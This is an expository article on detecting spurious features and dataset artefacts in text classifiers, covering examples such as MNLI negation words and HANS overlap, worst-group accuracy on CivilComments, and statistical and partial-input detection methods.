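# Detecting spurious features and dataset bias in text classifiers, and choosing a detector for the type of bias

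## What spurious features are and the forms they take in text

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and gives it one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are text classifiers, as are the systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative or flag abusive comments for a moderator. Most are now neural networks, and nobody writes their classification rules by hand. Developers collect texts that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to match those labels as closely as possible.

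Written out, with training texts $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, the procedure looks for the classifier $f$ that makes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

as small as possible. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as $f$ gives the correct label less probability. Nothing in the formula concerns why a label is correct, so any property of the texts that lowers the average penalty is as good as any other.

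Developers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set of labelled examples that they kept out of training. But the training and test examples usually come from one collection, made by the same people in the same way, so they share the same accidental patterns. If every negative review in a collection mentions a certain actor and no positive review does, a classifier that only looks for the actor's name will get a perfect score.

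Something similar happened with the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI), one of the most used datasets in the field. In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) published MNLI's 433,000 sentence pairs in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took the premises from ten genres of American English, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls, and paid crowdworkers to write the hypotheses. For each premise, workers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. This gives equal numbers of the three labels, but it also lets the workers'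 writing habits into the data. For example, an easy way to write a definitely incorrect sentence is to add "not" or "never" to a correct one.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers had learned a different rule, that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all occur in it. In the MNLI training data, they counted 2,158 pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. The rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". It wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis, because that premise contains the same words. To test whether classifiers followed the rule, they built an adversarial test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), with 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Half of the pairs fit the rule or a narrower version of it,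 and the other half break it.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test set after training on MNLI, but that score did not reveal how poorly it would do on HANS. On the HANS pairs that break the word-matching rule, BERT and three older models mostly scored below 10%, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right in which subject and object trade places ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). Crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS and linguists 97%, which suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the models' scores. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes did not come from the word-matching rule.

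### Spurious correlations, shortcuts and artefacts

Researchers use many names for this problem. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of machine learning in general, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define separate terms for patterns in the dataset and the model's use of them. They treat each example as a set of features, where a feature can be anything from one word to the topic of the whole text. The relevant features are those that should determine the label if the classifier solves the task as intended. A *spurious correlation* is an association in the data between the label and an irrelevant feature, which is called a *spurious feature*. A *shortcut* arises when a trained model bases its decisions on a spurious feature. The older nickname for this is Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the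 questioner's face.

Spurious correlations have two origins in this account. World-induced correlations exist before anyone collects data. In the survey's running example, a classifier has to judge the bird in a photograph, but waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so the background correlates with the label in any representative sample. Sampling-induced correlations exist only because the dataset is a distorted sample of the world, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures. In work on text, researchers usually call a spurious correlation a *dataset artefact* if it came from how people collected, wrote or labelled the data. The negation words in MNLI are largely an artefact. Better data collection can remove an artefact, while a world-induced correlation will come back with every new sample.

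Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, cut the matter more finely, by the causal route through which the correlation enters:

- The label can produce the feature. An MNLI worker who has to write a contradiction reaches for "not".
- A hidden cause can produce both. A professional critic may write formally and also give low ratings, which ties formal language to low ratings.
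- The selection of examples can create the association. If comments about a minority reach the annotators mainly when someone has already reported them as abusive, the harmless ones hardly appear in the dataset.

They set up all three situations in each of three datasets, using a small classifier built on a compressed version of BERT, and reversed the correlation in the test data. Ordinary training did worse than a method designed to discard unstable features in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Ordinary training therefore seems to be vulnerable in all three situations, though to very different degrees.

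Steinmann and colleagues collect several reasons why a model might use a spurious feature when relevant ones are available. The spurious feature is often simpler to learn. The relevant features may also be noisier, in which case the spurious feature is the better predictor on the data at hand. A very large network can also memorise the few exceptions to the spurious pattern instead of learning what they have in common.

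A spurious feature can affect a classifier even when it is rare in the training data. Researchers often work with a *planted shortcut*, a spurious feature they insert on purpose so that they know which feature is spurious. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted an actor's name in film reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained the name, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. The effect was already substantial at 0.1%.

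### Six forms of spurious feature

Spurious features in text take several forms, and the form determines what a detector has to examine. A *detector* here is any method that reports candidate spurious features or tests a suspected one. "Bias" in the table below means only that something is associated with a label, whether or not prejudice is involved.

| Bias type | What goes with the label | Example |
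|---|---|---|
| Word | A single word or fixed phrase | "Never" in a hypothesis goes with contradiction |
| Pattern | Several words, only in combination or in a certain order | "3 out of 10" in a film review goes with negative |
| Structural | Length, layout or formatting | Long reviews are mostly negative, short ones mostly positive |
| Relational | A relation between two parts of the input | A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words goes with entailment |
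| Style | Register, tone or manner of writing | Formal beer reviews go with low ratings |
| Concept | A topic, entity or group, in any wording | Comments that mention Muslims go with toxic |

The distinction between word bias and pattern bias matters because a count of single words can miss a biased phrase. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found numerical ratings such as "3 out of 10" in at least 12% of the reviews in IMDB, a widely used set of film reviews. The token "3" on its own occurs in both positive and negative reviews. But when Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, counted training reviews with phrases like "3 out of 10" or "4 out of 10", they found 41, all negative. A classifier can evidently learn this pattern. *Explaining NLP Models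 via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a program that searched for small edits that would flip an IMDB classifier's prediction. It swapped ratings such as "4/10" and "10/10" far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest.

Structural and relational biases can't be tied to any particular word. Length is a property of the whole text. Overlap is a relation between two texts, so the same word may be shared in one pair but not in the next. Overlap bias also occurs outside MNLI. In a collection of question pairs from the website Quora, Friedman and colleagues found that most of the features that best predicted "paraphrase" were matching words or phrases in the two questions.

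The beer example of style bias comes from *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which sorts shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept. The paper attributes the low ratings in that example to the severity of professional reviewers. A review can be formal without containing any single word that marks it as formal.

There is no sharp boundary between concept bias and word bias. Ebert and colleagues trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's editors, and it gave the sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a 0.85 probability of being toxic. If only the word "gay" raises the probability, this is word bias. If "lesbian", "same-sex couple" and "his husband" also raise it, the classifier has associated the label with a group of people, which is concept bias, and no list of suspicious words will be complete.

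### CivilComments and worst-group accuracy

The standard dataset for this last problem is CivilComments, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). It contains nearly two million online comments with toxicity labels. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments appeared on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and up to ten people labelled most of them. A comment counts as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, annotators also recorded which identity groups the text mentions. Borkan and colleagues list several possible reasons why toxicity classifiers associate words like "gay" and "muslim" with abuse: who comments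 online, the annotators' prejudices, and how comments were chosen for labelling.

Average accuracy hides such errors, because the comments that suffer from them are few. Take an invented test set of 1,000 comments, 100 of which mention some identity group:

| Group | Comments | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic, no mention | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Toxic, no mention | 100 | 80 | 80% |
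| Toxic, mention | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Not toxic, mention | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The classifier labels 934 comments correctly, an accuracy of 93.4%, but it mislabels more than half of the harmless comments that mention the group. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and feature, is 40%.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied this measure to MNLI with six groups: the three labels, each with and without the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

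*WILDS* (Koh and colleagues, 2020), a collection of benchmarks for data that differ between training and use, defines sixteen groups in CivilComments from eight identities and two labels. A standard classifier scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst group. Toxicity is correlated with the identity mentioned. In the test set, about 32% of the comments that mention Black people are toxic, against 9% of those that mention Christians. Even when Koh and colleagues trained a model to balance the two labels, it recognised only 72.2% of the harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with 92.6% of those that mention Christians.

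As a detector, the measure can only test for features someone already suspects, because somebody has to name the feature before there are any groups to compare. A low score can also have causes other than a shortcut. Koh and colleagues point out that annotators may disagree more often about comments on some groups, which would make the labels noisier and those groups harder for any classifier.

### Features that are needed but not sufficient

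Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many of the best-known spurious features in text are ones a classifier should not ignore. A classifier can ignore the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", because the review is positive without it. But if the premise is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", nobody can tell what the label should be once "not" is blanked out.

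They make the contrast precise with two quantities from the theory of causation. Write $Y(X=x)$ for the correct label that a text would have if one set the feature $X$ to the value $x$. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) of the feature for a label $y$, averaged over contexts, are

$$\mathrm{PN}=p\big(Y(X\neq x)\neq y \mid X=x,\,Y=y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=p\big(Y(X=x)=y \mid X\neq x,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

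The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing a feature from a text with label $y$ changes the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label changes that label to $y$. Irrelevant features, such as the director's name, are low on both. Negation words have high PN and low PS for contradiction, since they often affect the label but don't determine it alone. Word overlap follows the same pattern for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis both lowers the overlap and removes the entailment.

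Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They acknowledge that, read strictly, this makes almost every feature of language spurious, since context can always change the label. The definition is also hard to reconcile with the survey's, under which negation is a relevant feature and its correlation with contradiction is not spurious. Part of that correlation comes from what "not" means and part from the habits of crowdworkers, and probably only the second part should count as spurious.

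The right repair therefore depends on whether the feature is irrelevant or necessary. Changing an irrelevant feature should not change a classifier's predictions, but a classifier that ignored a necessary feature such as a negation word could not understand negation. Joshi and colleagues repeatedly erased individual features from the internal activations of RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT. Erasing a planted "!!" at the end of the hypothesis barely changed accuracy, but erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on the minority examples they tracked. When a model misuses a necessary feature, it has not learned how the feature combines with the rest of the sentence, as in a double negation. It can learn this only from more examples of the rare combinations or from better general knowledge of language.

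It also makes HANS results harder to interpret. Changing the label while holding word overlap fixed requires changing something else, and HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs that have high overlap and are not entailments. BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailment pairs right on HANS and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs, while RoBERTa-large got 56.2% and 93.6%. Part of the failure on HANS therefore comes from unfamiliar grammar, so the size of the drop on such a test is a poor measure of how strongly a model depends on the feature.

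### Who decides that a feature is spurious

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing what the classifier is for. Steinmann and colleagues note that if someone wanted to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one, even in the same data. Similarly, "3 out of 10" in a film review is excellent evidence, and a classifier ought to use it, if the purpose is to recover the reviewer's verdict on a website where people type in scores. The same rating is a shortcut if the classifier is meant to learn to recognise opinions in prose, for later use on texts without scores.

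A detector can show that a phrase goes with a label, and perhaps that a model depends on it, but whether the phrase is spurious depends on the purpose of the task, which is not in the data. Some methods therefore leave that judgement to a person who knows the subject. Others rely on an assumption, for instance that spurious features are the ones that are easy to learn, or that a minority of examples lacks them. These assumptions often hold, but they can also lead a method to miss spurious features or to flag relevant ones, some of which are easy to learn too.

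Estimating PN and PS also requires a person. A language model can fill in the blank where "not" used to be, but someone still has to read and label the altered text. Joshi and colleagues think that knowledge of the subject is often enough to judge whether a feature's PN and PS are each high or low.

### Correlated, encoded, relied on

Detectors also differ in what their findings describe, and this difference is easy to miss when comparing results from different methods. Some detectors measure correlations in the data by counting. For example, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that "never" is associated with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86, meaning that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word as for pairs without it. This correlation is a property of MNLI and doesn't depend on any classifier.

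A feature is *encoded* in a model if one can recover it from the model's internal activations, usually by training a second, very simple classifier to predict it from them. A model can encode a feature without using it. Joshi and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-large on a version of MNLI in which they had removed the correlation between overlap and label. Their simple classifier could still identify high-overlap pairs from the activations, with 91.5% accuracy compared with 90.5% before. One would expect a competent model to encode overlap, since it helps to determine the right answer in combination with other features.

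A classifier *relies* on a feature if its prediction changes when the feature changes and everything relevant stays the same. One can test an irrelevant feature, such as the director's name, by swapping it and checking whether the prediction changes. Deleting a necessary feature, such as the word "not", may change the correct label, so the test requires a *counterfactual edit*, a small rewrite that removes the feature but keeps the correct label. For example, "The differential will not grow" can become "The differential will stay the same". If the classifier predicted contradiction before the edit and is less confident after it, it relied on the word "not".

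Ravuru and Srivastava tested reliance in this way on ten features correlated with labels in MNLI. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. The features RoBERTa did not rely on included some tied to contradiction. Both models had trained on MNLI, so counting correlations in the dataset could not have revealed this difference.

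## Counting words, patterns and partial inputs in the dataset

The simplest detectors examine only the labelled texts. A developer can run them before training anything and can read the texts behind each result.

### One word and one label

Much of this work uses the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), MNLI's predecessor. Its premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in the same way as for MNLI. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,381 training examples with the word "nobody", of which 2,368 are contradictions. The training set has 549,367 examples. If exactly a third of them are contradictions, the counts form this 2×2 table:

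| | Contradiction | Other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "nobody" | 2,368 | 13 | 2,381 |
| Without "nobody" | 180,754 | 366,232 | 546,986 |
| Total | 183,122 | 366,245 | 549,367 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the label's share among texts with the word $w$ to its share overall:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,y)=\log_2\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

For "nobody" this is $\log_2(0.9945/0.3333)\approx 1.58$. Zero would mean no association, and the maximum with three equally common labels is $\log_2 3\approx 1.585$.

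If the top row of the table holds the counts $a$ and $b$ and the next row $c$ and $d$, the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{ad}{bc}=\frac{2{,}368\times 366{,}232}{13\times 180{,}754}\approx 369$$

The z-statistic measures how surprising the label's share would be if the word had nothing to do with the label. It divides the gap between the observed share $\hat p$ and the expected share $p_0$ by the spread that chance alone would produce in $n$ occurrences:

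$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}=\frac{0.9945-0.3333}{\sqrt{0.3333\times 0.6667/2{,}381}}\approx 68$$

Chance rarely produces a value above 2, so there is no doubt about "nobody".

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ranked the words in SNLI and MNLI by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, and traced many of the results to the crowdworkers' habits. "Sleeping" is associated with contradiction because it conflicts with almost any activity in a caption, and "cat" probably because so many of the photos show dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, apparently because workers imitated the one worked example in the SNLI instructions, whose entailed hypothesis was about animals outdoors. None of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI occurs in more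 than 3.2% of the contradictions, so the artefact consists of many small habits.

The same table works for any feature that is either present or absent, such as a phrase, a typo or a unit that a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active units) finds in a language model. Gururangan and colleagues found a structural bias by counting the words in each hypothesis. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) added tense, sentiment, typos, names and word overlap to the list. In RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the strongest features were "above", "b" and "c", probably from answers like "all of the above" or "both B and C". In a dataset that its makers had deliberately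 balanced, the only feature left was word overlap, which was also the only one on the list that involves both parts of the input. Counting can only detect bias in features that someone has thought to define.

### Rare words, many tests and large samples

PMI ignores how often a word occurs. A word that appears once in SNLI, in a contradiction, has a PMI of 1.585, so it ranks above "nobody". Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to every count, which lowers the one-off word's share of contradictions from 100% to 33.6%, but lowers the share for "nobody" only to 92%. The z-statistic accounts for frequency without this correction and gives the one-off word a score of 1.4, too low to flag it.

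Testing a whole vocabulary creates a different problem. With 20,000 words and 3 labels there are 60,000 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 3,000 of them will come out positive even if no word has anything to do with any label. One remedy is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features flagged. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts from the p-value of each test, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there is no association. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

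$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and flags the features with the $k$ smallest p-values. With $q=0.05$, no more than about one in twenty flagged features should be a false positive on average.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses the stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With SNLI's 28,000 words and a significance level of 1%, a word needs a z-score of about 5 to be significant. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this if 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 35.7%.

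Neither correction helps with the opposite problem, which is that almost any deviation is statistically significant in a large dataset. Suppose a word occurs 10,000 times and 36% of its examples have a certain label, where 33.3% would be expected. The z-statistic is about 5.7, but guessing that label whenever the word appears would be right 36% of the time instead of 33.3%.

| Word | Occurrences | Share of the label | PMI | z |
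|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off word | 1 | 100% | 1.585 | 1.4 |
| "Nobody" | 2,381 | 99.5% | 1.577 | 68 |
| Common word | 10,000 | 36% | 0.11 | 5.7 |

A list of suspect words needs a measure of how strongly each word is associated with a label, such as the label share or the odds ratio, as well as a significance test. The z-values tend to be too high when texts are long, because Gardner and colleagues count every appearance of a word separately, and four uses of "boring" in one review are not independent pieces of evidence.

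In SNLI, the words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", and Gardner and colleagues think such mild correlations matter too. They gave single words as input to an SNLI-trained ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The high-z words raised the probability of their label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points on average. These averages don't show how much a word like "for" contributes, because strongly skewed words like "nobody" have some of the highest z-values. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence.

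### Is every correlated word spurious?

A significant word may still be one that a classifier ought to use. Gardner and colleagues take the radical view that in a language-understanding task it never is. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature $x_i$ carries any information about the label, which for two labels means

$$p(y\mid x_i)=0.5\quad\text{for every } i$$

Their reason is that context can always change what a word contributes. "Amazing" can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. If a dataset links the word to a label anyway, the link reflects how people happened to write or select the texts.

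They model this selection by supposing that people draw reviews from a balanced source but, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, discard the review with probability $r$ and draw again. The dataset then has, on average, $1-r$ negative reviews containing the word for every positive one, so the positive share of these reviews is $1/(2-r)$, or 52.6% when $r=0.1$. That share gives a z of 0.5 after 100 occurrences and 5.3 after 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way therefore pushes more words over the threshold without changing the bias.

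The argument is fairly easy to accept for natural language inference, because the label concerns a relation between two sentences and one word should not settle it, but it is harder to accept for sentiment. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. The two words could have identical counts, yet only "pizza" is spurious in the sense that matters for a classifier's reliability, since the next set of reviewers may not like pizza but will still use "amazing" as praise.

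Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar, in which each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase and an adjective, to show how unrealistic the competency condition is. Suppose reviewers write plainly 90% of the time ("was delicious", "was disappointing") and otherwise negate the opposite ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, 90% of those with "delicious" are then positive, even though nobody selected which reviews to include. To make both "delicious" and "wasn't" uninformative, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones would have to use a negation. Even in that balanced dataset, changing either word would change the correct label. So whether a word correlates with the label doesn't show whether it affects the label.

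Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. In their example, the training set consists of "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each of the four words appears in one positive and one negative example. A model can still memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance the pairs, then the triples, and so on, but a model could learn nothing from a dataset in which every combination is balanced.

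Gardner and colleagues concede that a link between "amazing" and praise is useful for classifying reviews, and object to it only as evidence that a machine understands language. Their test is therefore a good filter for shortcuts in tasks like inference, but not in sentiment classification. When Friedman and colleagues ranked the features of the IMDB reviews, words with strong sentiment were among the highest, as expected, and a person had to read past them to find shortcuts like ratings and actors' names. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the subject can separate spurious correlations from legitimate ones.

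### Hiding half the input

A developer can use a partial-input test to check a whole part of the input rather than single words. The developer deletes a part that the task should require, trains a new classifier on the rest and measures its accuracy on test examples with the same part deleted. If the classifier does much better than always guessing the most common label, the remaining part contains clues to the label.

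In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier based on words and word pairs to label hypotheses without their premises. It reached 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI, where guessing the most common label gives about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. It beat the most common label on six of them. Four of the ten show the range:

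| Dataset | How people made it | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best full-input result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Templates filled from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, whose hypotheses describe the participants in an event ("The judge was aware of the dismissing"), the classifier given only the hypothesis scored higher than every published system that also used the premise.

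Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) used three language models to write SNLI-style hypotheses, and hypothesis-only classifiers again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

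Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The partial-input test alone doesn't establish this, because a model that sees both sentences may use the premise. The hard examples could also be hard for other reasons.

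Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise when the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a caption about a green field. In the edited version, the girl sits on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would get every edited example wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% for the sixth, neutral to entailment. Its average was about 73%, compared with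 91% on the normal test set, so it mostly used the premise but was probably still influenced by the artefacts.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of language models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, makes the same distinction. It tests whether a judge follows a cue by moving the cue within the record of the run and leaving the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue.

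A low partial-input score doesn't mean that a dataset is free of spurious features. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) split a code for the label between the premise and the hypothesis, so that each half is meaningless alone. A classifier that sees only one sentence gains nothing from the code, but a full-input model can use it to label every example correctly. They also found a naturally occurring case in SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise, a gain equal to about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Captions that mention a camera tend to describe people smiling at it, and when the added noun was "camera", BERT correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction.

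### Language models that guess the missing question

Modern language models complicate the partial-input test because they can sometimes infer the missing input. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) applied the test to multiple-choice benchmarks by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet the answer options without the question. One set of options contains styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It could also notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it.

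To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues had the models reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question. They flagged an item only if the models chose correctly and another language model judged that the guessed question differed from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of labelled items. Across 12 benchmarks, removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten language models.

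The large drop on TruthfulQA shows that choices-only accuracy alone is a poor measure of shortcuts in today's models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from the written reasoning of 12 models, which recalled facts and eliminated options as well as following patterns in the choices. But a correctly guessed question doesn't prove that a model inferred it from the choices and then answered it. Balepur and colleagues also found 47% of TruthfulQA online, so a model may recognise the options and remember the question. It may also pick the option that differs from the rest and only afterwards think of a question that fits.

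### Patterns that word counts miss

A partial-input test doesn't identify the feature it detects, and a word count can find only features on its list. Friedman and colleagues tried to avoid both limits by having a program learn the patterns from the texts. They used a probabilistic grammar, a set of sentence-building rules that each have a probability. For example, a symbol might become "3 out of 10" in some fraction of cases and "my grade: D" in another.

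The procedure runs as follows:

1. The program adjusts the rules' probabilities until the grammar makes the training texts as likely as possible. It does not see the labels at this stage.
2. It finds the most likely tree for each text, which shows how the rules would build that text.
3. It collects every complete branch of these trees, each of which corresponds to a word or phrase.
4. It ranks the branches by their mutual information with the label, then groups those that come from the same symbol and favour the same label.

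If $Z$ is 1 for texts that contain the branch and 0 for the others, and $Y$ is the label, the mutual information is

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}\sum_{y}p(y,z)\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

Unlike PMI, mutual information averages over all texts, so a feature ranks high only if it is both common and informative about the label. In the SNLI example, "nobody" has more than 150 times the mutual information of the common word with a share of 36%.

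The last step groups different phrases into one pattern, which a word count would not do. In the IMDB reviews, one symbol produced ratings out of ten, letter grades and star ratings. Another produced durations such as "90 minutes" and "2 hours", which are nearly three times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, presumably because bored viewers mention the length of a film.

For pairs of sentences, Friedman and colleagues used a grammar that builds both sentences at once and aligns their words, leaving a blank where a word has no match. This alignment captures part of the relational bias described in the previous section. In SNLI, 91% of pairs are contradictions when the premise has "man" or "dog" where the hypothesis has "woman" or "cat", and 72% are neutral when the hypothesis adds an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". The word "woman" or "tall" alone would be a much weaker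 clue to the label.

BERT did worse on examples that break these patterns. On validation pairs that swap verbs such as "standing" and "sitting", it was right 99.4% of the time when the pair had the usual label and 55.6% of the time when it didn't. Part of this gap may exist because the exceptions are harder, so Friedman and colleagues also constructed pairs in which an object in the hypothesis has a different colour from something else in the premise. For example, the premise "Two black dogs splash around" is paired with the hypothesis "The dogs are playing with a white ball". The correct label is neutral, but for 71% of the examples BERT had originally got right, it answered contradiction on at least one altered version. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the accuracy gap.

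For sentence pairs, the method's computation grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so Friedman and colleagues left out pairs whose lengths multiplied to 225 or more, such as two 15-word sentences. This excluded about 20% of SNLI and 30% of the Quora question pairs. A grammar of phrases also can't naturally represent a whole review's length or tone. Some of the patterns it finds are legitimate, since a man in the premise and a woman in the hypothesis often do make a contradiction.

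### Whether balancing the data changes the model

If correlations in the data cause shortcuts, weakening them should weaken the shortcuts. Serrano and colleagues checked this for thousands of words at once. They first designed a test for model bias that uses ordinary test data, which has the same correlations as the training data. For each suspicious word, they divided the test examples containing it into those with the word's usual label and those with another label. A model that has learned the correlation should be more accurate on the examples with the usual label.

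Their permutation test checks whether the difference could be due to chance by considering every way of distributing the model's correct answers over the examples. For example, if a word has eight usual examples and two unusual ones, and the model gets only the eight usual ones right, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/45, or about 2%, because there are 45 ways to place two errors among ten examples. Serrano and colleagues pooled the 50 words with the highest z for each label, leaving out very common words like "the", so they needed only one test per model.

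They then gave each training example a weight, chosen so that every word would go equally with all labels as far as possible. The average gap between a word's label shares and an even split fell in three datasets: SNLI, the Quora questions and QNLI, in which a classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. In MNLI, where the gap was small to begin with, it grew. For the three successes, they trained RoBERTa-large three times on the original data and three times on the reweighted data:

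| Dataset | Average gap, single words | Average gap, word pairs | p-values of the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | below 10⁻²² → below 10⁻¹³ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.006 to 0.053 → 0.26 to 0.76 |
| Quora questions | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | below 10⁻¹⁶ → below 10⁻⁴ |

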